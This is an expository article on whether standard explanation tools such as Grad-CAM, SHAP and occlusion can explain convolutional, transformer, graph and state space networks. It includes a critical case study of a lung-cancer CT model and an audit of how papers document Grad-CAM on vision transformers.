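# Whether some neural networks resist explanation by standard tools, and what that would mean for oversight

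## How explanation methods work and what they need from a network

Some papers that present a neural network warn that the usual tools cannot explain it because of its structure. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) gives a mild version of this warning. It notes that Mamba networks lack the readily accessible attention matrices that people use to explain transformers, which makes Mamba models harder to debug and to apply with confidence in sensitive fields. In medicine, for example, a radiologist who reads "pneumonia, 91 per cent" on a screen may want to see which part of the X-ray produced the figure. If no tool can show her, she has to decide how much weight to give the figure without that help.

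A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its architecture is the fixed arrangement of layers and connections, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced without changing the model's architecture or training. Most of the tools at issue produce a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a pixel, a patch, a word) a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. Scores drawn as colours over an image form a heat map.

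### Four kinds of network

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to some pattern, and the layer records the strength of the response at each position in a grid called a feature map. A high value in the upper left of the grid means that the filter found its pattern in the upper left of the image. Later layers apply filters to the earlier maps in the same way, and the grids become coarser, but a cell in the last convolutional layer still corresponds roughly to a region of the image.

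*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which starts by cutting an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, adds a learned marker of its place in the sequence, and puts one extra vector, the class token, in front. The tokens then exchange information through attention. Each token computes a weight for every token in the sequence and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents. The weights form a table, the attention matrix, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each sending one. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a convolutional network has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhood built into each layer, whereas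 a vision transformer's attention layers are global and the model must learn nearly all spatial relations from data. A patch token initially represents only its own patch, but by the later layers it contains information from all over the image.

Graph networks take in nodes and the links between them, such as atoms and bonds. Each layer updates a node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents this as an extension of convolution to data that are not arranged in a regular grid of rows and columns.

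A state space model reads a sequence in order and carries information forward in a running state. At step $t$ it computes

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the new element, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The matrix $\bar{A}$ governs how much of the old state persists, $\bar{B}$ what enters from the new element, and $C$ what the layer reads out. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let these quantities depend on the input, so that the model can keep one element and forget another. Vision versions feed image patches through such layers as a sequence, usually in both directions. No attention matrix appears anywhere in the computation.

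### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

The most direct way to learn whether part of an image matters to a classifier is to hide it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the original occlusion test, in which the experimenter covers one part of the image after another with a grey square and records the classifier's output. If the output drops sharply when a region is covered, the classifier relied on that region.

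LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many regions of an image at once. As *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes, the method divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of similar intensity, and switches off random subsets of them. It runs the network on each altered image, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels were on. The coefficients of this linear model, called a surrogate, serve as the explanation.

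SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For a set $\Omega$ of input parts, the share of part $u$ is

$$\phi_u=\sum_{U\subseteq\Omega\setminus\{u\}}\frac{|U|!\,(|\Omega|-|U|-1)!}{|\Omega|!}\,\big[v(U\cup\{u\})-v(U)\big],$$

where $v(U)$ is the model's score when only the parts in $U$ are visible. The bracket is the gain from adding $u$ to a given group, and the fraction weights the groups so that $\phi_u$ is the average gain over every order in which the parts could arrive.

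In a made-up example, a model's input has two regions, A and B. The model scores 0 with neither visible, 1 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 3 with both. A adds 1 if it is revealed first and 3 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley share is the average, 2. B adds 0 or 2, so its share is 1. The shares sum to the full score of 3. Occlusion gives A a drop of 3 and B a drop of 2, which sum to 5 because each drop counts the joint effect in full. The number of model runs needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of parts, so in practice people estimate them by sampling.

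None of this requires a look inside the network. It follows that the broadest form of the claim, that no standard tool will run on this architecture, is false for any model that someone can run on altered inputs. (A caveat on names: as Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, explain, some fast variants of SHAP give up this generality. TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models, and DeepSHAP passes scores backwards through the network and so needs its internals.)

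These methods have drawbacks. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that perturbing an image pixel by pixel can take several hours. Munroe and colleagues add that a half-hidden scan no longer resembles anything in the training data, so a change in the output may reflect the strangeness of the image rather than the importance of the hidden part. They also note that occlusion maps change with the size and shade of the patch. But these problems affect ordinary convolutional networks too, so they give no reason to call one particular architecture inexplicable.

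### Methods that need gradients

An input gradient consists of the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. Each derivative measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. The method requires a differentiable path from input to score. Networks trained by gradient descent already have most of this path, so the obstacle tends to be lack of access to the network. For example, a hospital that sends scans to a vendor's server and gets back only a probability cannot run the backward pass.

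The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. When a model's confidence is very high, its score may level off so that no slight change to any pixel moves it, and the gradient is then close to zero even at the pixels that determined the answer. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradients at small steps along a path from a baseline image, such as an all-black one, to the real image. Munroe and colleagues report that it tends to highlight more relevant features than the plain gradient does, though noise from the parts of the path where the score is flat can remain.

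### CAM and Grad-CAM

The heat maps most at issue in these claims come from a line of methods that began with class activation mapping, or CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that a certain type of convolutional network gives away its own explanation. In that type, global average pooling reduces each of the last feature maps to a single number, and one linear layer weights and adds the numbers to get the class score. Both steps are sums, so one can swap their order:

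$$S_c=\sum_k w_{k,c}\Big(\sum_p f_k(p)\Big)=\sum_p M_c(p),\qquad\text{where}\quad M_c(p)=\sum_k w_{k,c}\,f_k(p).$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, $p$ runs over the positions in the grid, $f_k(p)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and $w_{k,c}$ is that map's weight for the class. The values of $M_c$ sum exactly to $S_c$, apart from a constant term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. The map therefore divides the score among positions without approximating any computation after the last feature maps.

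Few popular networks had this form. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers from AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, insert the pooling layer, and retrain on 1.3 million images. In most cases the altered networks lost one or two percentage points of classification performance, but AlexNet's error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and fell to 44.9 only after they added two more convolutional layers. So in 2015 the architecture of most image classifiers ruled out the heat map, if the heat map meant CAM.

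Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping to lift that restriction. Where CAM reads its weights off the final layer, Grad-CAM estimates them from gradients, which exist whatever differentiable layers come after the feature maps:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

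The symbol $y^c$ stands for the score of class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities. $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of the chosen layer, $A_{ij}^k$ is its value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. The derivative measures how strongly the score responds to a small change at that position, and $\alpha_k^c$ averages this response over the whole map, giving one importance weight per map. The second formula multiplies each map by its weight and adds up the results. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the class. The result $L^c$ has the size of the feature maps, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network, and software enlarges it to cover the image.

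The method requires no retraining, and on a network of Zhou's type its map matches CAM up to scale. On other networks the weights come from a linear approximation, and a later section addresses the proof of when the map is exact. Stefani and colleagues describe two limits built into the formula, which discards negative evidence and cannot produce a map finer than the feature map it uses.

Selvaraju and colleagues offered Grad-CAM for any architecture based on a convolutional network. Besides gradients, it needs a layer whose values are labelled by both position and channel (the feature map a value belongs to). Graph networks have such layers, since each node has a vector and can stand in for a position. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) adapted CAM and Grad-CAM to molecules in this way, and *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks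 in Computational Pathology* (2020) defines a Grad-CAM score for every node and averages it over the layers for smoothness. The results are harder to read than they are for images. *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method* (2019) observes that anyone can see when a heat map covers the frog in a picture and not the background, while a coloured graph shows the viewer no such object.

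Vision transformers have too many candidates for the feature map. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places inside each block where a user could take it, and two ways to compute the weights, from the patch tokens' gradients or from the class token's. The standard base model has twelve blocks, which makes 144 combinations, not counting further variants. Wall and colleagues computed maps for a single picture of a terrier across these options. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

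### Methods that need particular parts

An attention map takes the class token's row of the attention matrix and arranges its 196 weights back into a 14 by 14 grid. Attention rollout combines all the layers by adding a term to each layer's matrix for the connections that let a token skip the layer, then multiplying the matrices together. These maps need attention matrices, which a plain convolutional network does not have and a state space model does not explicitly compute. They also do not depend on the class being explained, so the rollout map for "pneumonia" is the same as the one for "healthy".

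Relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, a unit with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. Ideally, the relevance in every layer adds up to the original score, a property called conservation, but most implementations lose a little relevance because they add a small stabilising term to the division.

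The proportional rule suits layers that add their inputs, but other layers need their own rules. Mamba's gates, for example, multiply two internal signals, $o = u \cdot v$. Removing either factor brings the output to zero, so treating them symmetrically means crediting each with all of $o$. Stefani and colleagues show that this doubles the total relevance at the gate. The method still produces a map, but its values no longer add up to the score. Later work supplied a rule that makes them add up again.

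| Method | What it needs | Where a gap can open |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, sampled SHAP | The ability to run the model on altered inputs | Cost, and unnatural inputs, on every architecture |
| Input gradients, Integrated Gradients | A differentiable path and access to it | Models behind an interface that returns outputs only |
| CAM | Spatial feature maps, then global average pooling, then one linear layer | Most networks, unless someone rebuilds and retrains them |
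| Grad-CAM | Gradients, and a layer with positions and channels | Vision transformers and state space models, where the user must choose the layer and its reading |
| Attention maps | Attention matrices | Plain convolutional networks; state space models as built |
| Relevance propagation | A rule for every type of layer | Any new layer type, such as Mamba's gates |

### Faithfulness and plausibility

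An explanation method can run without error and still produce an incorrect map. Researchers often mix up two meanings of "correct" here. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how right it looks to a person. A map can have either property without the other.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which are the wrong features to use. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. A reviewer who expected the map to highlight a stethoscope would have marked it as a failure, but the improvement is decent evidence that the map was faithful to the classifier.

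A test of faithfulness must therefore compare the heat map with the model's behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues hid patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the model's score changed, and correlated the changes with the heat maps. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for an older method, Guided Backpropagation. The ranking supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method, but 0.254 is low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and occlusion is itself an imperfect measure for the reasons given above.

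Stefani and colleagues trained convolutional, transformer and Mamba classifiers and compared their heat maps with recordings of where human viewers looked. This comparison, which they call the fidelity of the maps to human gaze, is a sound measure of agreement with people. But it cannot show whether a map matches the network, because the network may use regions nobody looks at. The same limit applies to a study they cite by Alqutayfi and colleagues, who asked domain experts to assess heat maps in disease classification. The experts found the maps from convolutional networks more coherent than those from vision transformers, and the researchers concluded that vision transformers do not suit Grad-CAM. That may be true, but expert approval is evidence of a map's plausibility, not its accuracy. If the transformer did spread its computation over the whole image, a scattered map would be accurate.

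### What "cannot be explained" can mean

With these distinctions in place, the claim divides into four different ones, and each needs its own kind of proof.

A software barrier exists when the method could work but the code does not expose what it needs. Mamba's fast implementation is a likely example. To save time, Gu and Dao's program never writes the full running state to the graphics processor's main memory, so a tool cannot read it from there. Gu and Dao do not present this as an obstacle to explanation, and a slower program could store the state. A researcher can establish a software barrier by identifying the missing quantity and showing that the method runs once the code exposes it, which also rules out the architecture as the cause. Zia and Malik document a related fault in how explanations are displayed. SHAP and LIME computed valid scores for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew text,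 but the plotting library drew the word labels so badly that text-recognition software misread between 82 and 98 per cent of the characters.

A definition is missing when an explanation method refers to something the network lacks and users must pick a substitute. The standard case is Grad-CAM on a vision transformer. To prove that a definition is missing, researchers identify the term in the formula that has no counterpart in the network and show that reasonable substitutes give different maps, as Wall and colleagues did with the terrier. A missing definition can be supplied later. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) rewrote the Mamba layer so that it yields attention matrices, and the PUMBA paper cites their result directly after its remark about the gap.

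An unfaithful result is harder to notice, because the method still runs and returns a picture. If a user applies Grad-CAM to the patch tokens that leave a vision transformer's last block, the map can come out nearly blank. The classifier uses only the class token, so changing the patch tokens at that point cannot affect the score, and their gradients are zero. A reader would conclude that no part of the image mattered, even though the class token had collected information from the patches in every earlier layer. Proving that a map is unfaithful requires an experiment, such as deleting the regions it ranks highest to see whether the output changes, or randomising the network's weights to see whether the map changes. Attributing the failure to the architecture also requires a control showing that the same method passes the same test on a different architecture, since a method can fail even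 on the type of network it was made for. Munroe and colleagues report that Guided Backpropagation, which was made for convolutional networks, produces maps on those networks that do not depend on the weights of the higher layers.

A formal limit is a proof that no explanation of a given form can meet a stated standard for a class of models. The two-region model from earlier gives a small example. Suppose A and B must each have one fixed score, and the visible regions' scores must always add up to the output. A alone gives 1 and B alone gives 0, so the two together would have to give 1, but they give 3. No such pair of scores exists. A later section covers a theorem about transformers and additive models that applies to a whole architecture. Only results like these justify "cannot" in the strict sense, and only for the stated form of explanation and the stated standard. The Shapley shares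 of 2 and 1 still meet the weaker standard that the scores sum to the full output.

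## Published reports of models that could not be visualised, and a survey of common practice

The published reports below describe practical obstacles, and none rests on a proof. Each describes its obstacle in a sentence or two of the methods section, and the reader has to work out what kind of obstacle it was. *Optimizing surgical decision-making for lung adenocarcinoma by preoperatively identifying pathological high-risk factors* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed case. It reports that the team could not make Grad-CAM maps for a network that reads CT scans of early lung cancers.

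### The lung cancer model

A surgeon removing a lung tumour can take out a whole lobe, or only part of one, which preserves more healthy lung. The smaller operation is generally considered safe unless the tumour has certain high-risk features, such as an aggressive growth pattern in more than 5 per cent of it, or tumour cells that have spread through the air spaces. Surgeons usually learn about these features during the operation from a frozen section, in which a pathologist freezes, slices and examines a piece of the tumour. Frozen sections miss many high-risk tumours, so Li and colleagues tried to predict the features from the CT scan before surgery.

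The model has two stages. A convolutional network, VGG16, turns each CT slice of the tumour (cropped to 60 by 60 pixels) into a list of 512 numbers. A graph network then links the slices as nodes and passes information between them. It gives a probability for each slice, and the program averages these into one score for the tumour. A score of 0.40 or more counts as high risk.

Li and colleagues fixed the weights and the threshold, then ran the model on 200 new patients. They generated each prediction before the operation and kept it from the surgeons and pathologists. They checked the predictions against the final pathology report, made later from the whole tumour.

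| | Model | Frozen section |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk tumours detected, out of 96 | 79 | 57 |
| Low-risk tumours correctly cleared, out of 104 | 78 | 96 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 59% |
| Specificity | 75% | 92% |

The two were almost equally accurate overall, with 157 correct answers for the model and 153 for frozen section. The model missed fewer dangerous tumours but raised more false alarms.

The two methods often disagreed. In 56 patients the model's score was high but the frozen section was negative. Final pathology found high-risk features in 33 of them and none in the other 23. Li and colleagues propose that a surgeon in this position could favour the larger operation. That would have been the better choice for the 33, but the other 23 would have lost extra lung tissue for no benefit. The surgeon therefore has good reason to ask what in the scan produced the score.

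Li and colleagues could not produce a Grad-CAM heat map for their model. They built the graph stage with tf_geometric, a software package for graph networks, which they write "encapsulates the internal hierarchical connections" and so prevents access to the feature maps that Grad-CAM needs. They show the output of the first convolutional layer of VGG16 instead.

These first-layer maps cannot show what drove a prediction. The first layer of VGG16 responds to windows of 3 by 3 pixels, which is enough to detect an edge or a change in brightness. The maps do not depend on the twelve convolutional layers that follow, or on the graph network after them. Replacing the graph network's weights with random ones would make the scores meaningless but leave the maps unchanged. A bright outline around a tumour in such a map therefore shows that the tumour has an edge in the image, but not whether the model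 used that edge.

*Ophthalmic imaging as a measure of cardiovascular and neurological health* (2025) reports a related experience with eye scans. Grad-CAM maps from the earliest convolutional layers "lacked semantic relevance", and maps from the deepest layers were too coarse to locate anything, so the researchers settled on the third layer. Even the early-layer maps used the gradient of the output, whereas the maps in the lung paper use no information about the output.

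In their methods section, Li and colleagues claim only that the maps give insight into the model's "initial feature extraction", which is fair. But in the discussion they credit the model with "retaining interpretability through the explicit graph structure". The graph specifies which slices may exchange information. If it links every slice to every other, as they describe it in one place, then two tumours with the same number of slices have the same graph, so the graph can't explain why one might score 0.05 and the other 0.95.

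The missing explanation also matters for the rest of the paper, because Li and colleagues make several claims about what the model has learned. They suggest that it does best on tumours with both hazy and solid parts because the contrast is informative. They also note that the tumours behind its false alarms had invasive-looking signs on CT, such as spiky edges. Both ideas are plausible, but they do not report testing the second by covering the spiky edges and checking whether the score falls.

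Li and colleagues offer one piece of statistical support, but it seems to describe the wrong group of patients, in which case it is no evidence about the model. They report that the patients whom the model rated high-risk included more men than the rest (44.6 against 25.2 per cent) and more people with a history of smoking, as did the patients who really had high-risk tumours. They take this as a sign that the model has picked up real biology. But these percentages fit groups of 65 and 135 patients, and according to their own table of results, the model flagged 105 patients, while frozen section flagged 65.

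Li and colleagues discuss the study's limitations at length but do not mention the lack of an explanation. They cover the single hospital, the East Asian patients, the modest amount of training data, the omitted high-risk features, and the fact that the predictions never influenced an operation.

### Did the software rule out a heat map?

The stated obstacle is a limitation of the software. Even if tf_geometric hides the outputs of its internal layers, there were still at least three ways to get an explanation.

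One is to pass the gradient through the graph network without stopping to read anything inside it. The feature maps that correspond to regions of the scan are in VGG16, which Li and colleagues could evidently open, since they displayed its first layer. They trained the graph network by gradient descent, so the software must already compute derivatives through it. It should therefore be possible to get the derivative of the score with respect to the 512 numbers that enter the graph network for each slice, and to carry it back from there to a late layer of VGG16. (This is an inference from the published design. Nobody has reported doing it.)

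The resulting map would still have a low resolution. VGG16 halves the width of the image four times before its last convolutional layers, so a 60-pixel crop becomes a grid of 3 by 3 cells. A heat map with nine cells gives little information about where in a small tumour the evidence lies. A layer one stage earlier would give 7 by 7 cells, which is better but still coarse. The small crop may well have limited the heat map more than the software package did.

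Another option in 2026 was to use Grad-CAM on the graph itself, with a score for each slice instead of each pixel. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues had already published *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* in 2019. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an experimental survey, they built graph versions of gradient maps, CAM, Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation. They compared the methods on fidelity, how much explanations differ between classes, and how few nodes each explanation picks out, and found Grad-CAM the most suitable for graphs of moderate size. *Exploring Explainability Methods for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that they demonstrated their tools on molecules and on graphs of objects in visual scenes. The tumours in the lung study averaged about 25 slices each (7,330 slices from 297 tumours), so their graphs were no larger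 than those of many drug molecules.

There was also a medical precedent. In 2020, *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* applied Grad-CAM, its refinement Grad-CAM++ and relevance propagation to graph networks. All three methods worked on an already trained network.

The underlying software was not to blame either. tf_geometric runs on TensorFlow, and Lin, Huang and colleagues (2022) also used TensorFlow to build the graph networks in *Identification of pan-kinase-family inhibitors using graph convolutional networks*. They trained the networks to recognise drugs that block whole families of related enzymes, then used Grad-CAM to score each atom. For the breast cancer drug lapatinib, the highest scores fell on nitrogen atoms in a double ring, and crystal structures show that one of these atoms is where the drug binds the enzyme. This agreement makes the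 scores plausible to a chemist, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the network. The study does establish that Grad-CAM runs on a graph network in TensorFlow once the layers are accessible.

The last option needs no access to the model's internals. Anyone who can run the model can remove one slice at a time and record how the score changes, which takes about 25 runs for an average tumour. For a finer map, they could cover one 10-by-10-pixel square at a time. With 36 squares per slice, this takes about 900 runs of a network that is small by current standards. The usual caveats about using occlusion on image classifiers apply.

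So the reported barrier blocked one method in one software package. It gives no reason to think that the model, or graph networks in general, can't be explained.

### What the graph network may compute

Even if the software were fixed, Grad-CAM would have another problem on this model. The problem depends on how the slices were linked, which Li and colleagues describe in two ways. In one passage the links reflect "axial spatial continuity and proximity", which suggests that neighbouring slices are linked more strongly than distant ones. In another they describe a "fully connected undirected graph", in which every slice is linked to every other. The following derivation assumes the second description, with links of equal strength and the standard type of graph layer.

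Lin and colleagues write out that standard layer, which comes from earlier work by Kipf and Welling:

$$F^{(l)}=\tilde{L}\,F^{(l-1)}\,W^{(l)},\qquad \tilde{L}=\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2},\qquad \tilde{A}=A+I.$$

Each row of $F$ is one node's vector, and $W$ holds the trained weights. $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so it keeps some of its own information. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of links each node has, including the one to itself, and dividing by these numbers stops well-connected nodes from dominating. In practice each layer then applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to every row separately.

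Now take a tumour with $n$ slices. If every slice has a link to every other slice and to itself, all entries of $\tilde{A}$ are 1, and every slice has $n$ links. Each entry of $\tilde{L}$ is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot 1\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1}{n}.$$

Multiplying by this matrix replaces every slice's vector with the average over all slices:

$$\big(\tilde{L}F\big)_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j=\bar{x}\qquad\text{for every slice } i.$$

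Suppose three slices each have a single feature, with values 2, 4 and 9. After the averaging step, all three have the value 5. The weights and the nonlinear function then give the same result for each slice. Averaging again in the next layer changes nothing, because the slices are already identical. Every slice ends with the same probability, so the final averaging of probabilities has no effect either. The graph network therefore reduces to an ordinary classifier $g$ applied to the averaged features, $p=g(\bar{x})$.

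If this is right, shuffling the slices of a tumour would not change its score. Li and colleagues found that their model beat six convolutional networks on patients from a second hospital. Its AUC (the chance that a random high-risk tumour gets a higher score than a random low-risk one) was 0.88, against 0.79 for the best of the six. They attribute the advantage to the graph capturing relations between slices. Under the assumptions above, it captures none, so the advantage must come from something else, perhaps from averaging the features before classifying instead of classifying each slice and averaging the results.

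It would also follow that Grad-CAM is the wrong tool for the graph layers. Grad-CAM scores each node by a weighted sum of the values in its vector, and after the first layer all the vectors are the same. Every slice would therefore get the same score, and a reader would conclude that the slices mattered equally, which is false in general. In the example, removing the slice with value 9 changes the average from 5 to 3, while removing the slice with value 4 changes it only to 5.5. An engineer who lifted the software barrier would therefore still get an unfaithful result. Computing the map from the features that enter the graph network, where the slices still differ, would avoid this problem, as would removing slices one at a time as above.

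The derivation's conclusion would fail if the links were weighted by distance or joined only neighbouring slices, because the slices would then keep different vectors. Li and colleagues write that each slice maintains "its own feature specificity", which is incompatible with the derivation. The result does not depend much on the link from each slice to itself. Without that link, slice $i$ receives the average of the others, which equals $\bar{x}+(\bar{x}-x_i)/(n-1)$. With 25 slices, any difference between a slice and the average shrinks to a twenty-fourth of its size and changes sign, so the slices still end up nearly identical.

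Anyone who has the trained model can easily settle the question by checking whether the probabilities for the slices are all equal. If they are, the derivation holds. The program already produces these probabilities before it averages them, and tf_geometric can't obscure them because they are the network's output.

### Obstacles reported for other models

In *Edge-Deployable Lightweight Deep Learning for Hypertensive Retinopathy Grading from En-Face OCT*, Şüyun, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) report an obstacle that does come from the architecture. They trained MobileViT, a small hybrid of convolutional network and transformer, to grade the damage that high blood pressure does to the retina. Each MobileViT block cuts a feature map into patch tokens, passes the tokens through attention, and puts them back on the original grid. Şüyun and colleagues state that the token representation inside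 a block "does not expose a spatially aligned convolutional activation tensor" that Grad-CAM can use directly. They therefore applied Grad-CAM to the final convolutional feature map, after the last block.

This is a mild case of a missing definition. The block puts the tokens back on the grid, so their positions are known and a user could rearrange them into a map. Grad-CAM's formula doesn't specify whether to do that, or at which step inside the block. Şüyun and colleagues avoided the question by moving to a layer where the formula applies as written.

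Their substitute may even be better than what it replaced. Their network applies global average pooling and one dense layer after the last feature map. If nothing else lies in between, the network has the form CAM was designed for, and Grad-CAM's map matches CAM's up to scale. That match isn't guaranteed for a map taken from inside a block.

They also report two further limits. The deployed system averages the outputs of five separately trained networks, but the maps come from just one. Grad-CAM needs a single set of feature maps, and five networks have five sets, so it is also undefined for the averaged system. And since the images are labelled only with an overall grade, not with the location of the damage, the researchers could not measure whether the maps highlighted it. They call their reading of the maps a qualitative appraisal.

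Occlusion would have worked on all five networks together. On the small computer that Şüyun and colleagues used for deployment, the five-network system takes 10.4 milliseconds per image. Covering a 256-by-256-pixel image with one 32-pixel square at a time takes 64 runs, or about two thirds of a second. That would have given an explanation of the system that patients would meet, with a grid of 8 by 8 cells. (For comparison, the last layer of the purely convolutional network in the same study has a grid of 7 by 7.)

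Another reported problem is that existing tools cannot handle the data. In *G3D-Vit, A Small Step Towards 3D Interpretability Of Vision Transformers*, Gillet, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) wanted to see which brain regions a vision transformer uses when it processes functional MRI volumes. They found that existing tools for vision transformers "often lacked 3D support or depended on specific architectures". Some tools for convolutional networks were also unreliable or incompatible when they tried them on a 3D version of a standard network.

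The lack of 3D support is a software barrier, because nothing in Grad-CAM's formula requires a flat image. The formula averages gradients over positions, and a position in a volume just needs a third coordinate. Gillet and colleagues established this by writing a working 3D version, which records activations and gradients at the transformer's final normalisation layer. They tested it on artificial volumes containing a hidden cube, after training the transformer to report where the cube was and what it contained. This is a sensible test, because a network that answers correctly must have used the cube. They report that the maps located the cube accurately, even in noisy volumes and when it did not line up with the patches. Patches smaller than the cube gave better maps. Their short abstract gives no scores, and they call for more tests before anyone relies on the method in a clinic.

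Spiking networks, whose units either fire or stay silent, are the usual example of networks without usable gradients. Each unit is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so a literal Grad-CAM map would be blank. Engineers who train these networks often replace the slope of the step with that of a smooth curve. The same replacement could produce a heat map, though strictly the map would describe the smoothed network. Methods that only change the input would be unaffected because they don't use gradients.

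### How often authors pass over the obstacle

Wall and colleagues looked for researchers who met an obstacle but did not report it to their readers. They studied Grad-CAM on vision transformers, the standard case of a missing definition, as the many different maps of the terrier showed. They wanted to know how often authors who use the method this way acknowledge the problem.

On 17 April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from three freely accessible sources: the open repository of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal *IEEE Access*. This left about 550 candidates, many of which only mentioned the two terms. They screened the candidates by hand for papers that applied Grad-CAM, or a closely related method,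 to a vision transformer. They then read all 175 remaining papers and recorded how each one justified the method.

| What the paper offers as the basis for its maps | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Justifies an adaptation to transformers, or cites one as its method | 26 | 15% |
| Cites such an adaptation without clearly using it | 18 | 10% |
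| Cites only a code library | 17 | 10% |
| Cites nothing | 13 | 7% |

In the largest group, readers learn that the authors used Grad-CAM and get a reference to a paper about convolutional networks. They can't tell from that reference which of the well over 100 possible maps for a standard vision transformer the authors drew. The code library is a little more informative because readers can look up what it does, but it contains no argument that the method suits transformers.

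Even the 26 papers in the second row use different methods. Thirteen of them each describe their own adaptation, and the other 13 use one of these. Nine of the adaptations were used by only one paper in the sample. Some adaptations weight the features of the patch tokens, which stays close to the original formula. Others multiply attention weights by their gradients, which is a different calculation with a different meaning.

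The consequences depend on how the maps are used. In 135 of the 175 papers they are only illustrations, so an ambiguous map may mislead a reader but does not affect the system. Another 17 papers use them in a quantitative analysis. In the remaining 23, the system itself uses the map, for example to choose which patches to hide or where to start outlining an object, so the undocumented choice can change the results.

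Wall and colleagues point out that the ambiguity also allows authors to pick the most convincing map, deliberately or not. The eye-scan study described above, *Ophthalmic imaging as a measure of cardiovascular and neurological health*, shows how easily this happens. When Grad-CAM gave no interpretable map, the study used another method or a neighbouring layer. It notes each switch in the figure legend, so a reader can allow for it. But "interpretable" is a judgement about how a map looks, so trying alternatives until one looks right selects for plausibility. If the network was using something uninterpretable, this procedure would tend to hide it. When a paper does not document how it chose a map, a reader cannot tell how many others the authors discarded.

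The audit has limits, most of which Wall and colleagues state themselves. The sample covers three sources and is not a census. Those sources mostly publish general computer vision, so the 58 per cent may not hold for radiology or ophthalmology journals. The coding required judgement, because many papers say too little to classify with confidence. Wall and colleagues also use "vision transformer" broadly enough to include ten hybrids with convolutional parts. A hybrid like MobileViT may have a suitable feature map, so citing only the original method is more defensible there. When a paper relied on an adaptation published elsewhere, Wall and colleagues added that publication to the sample. This must raise the share of papers that justify their method, so the true figure for the three sources is probably somewhat below 15 per cent.

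Most importantly, the audit did not test whether any of the maps are faithful. Neither citing only the original paper nor fully documenting an adaptation shows whether the resulting map is good. The audit does show that readers of most of these papers could not find out which map they were looking at.

The audit suggests that most authors with a problem like the one in the lung cancer report, or a worse one, don't mention it. A collection of papers reporting that a model could not be visualised would therefore mainly show which authors are candid, rather than which architectures are difficult. One of the 13 adaptations in the audit, which Xue and colleagues published in 2025, is for a vision transformer that classifies lung nodules. According to Wall and colleagues, its description leaves unclear where in the network the map comes from and how the method treats the class token. A doctor comparing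 the two lung papers would probably find the one with the heat map more reassuring. But Li and colleagues named their obstacle, so readers can check whether it was real, whereas they can't check the heat map without first asking Xue and colleagues how they made it.

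## Proofs about class activation maps: when the heat map matches the computation

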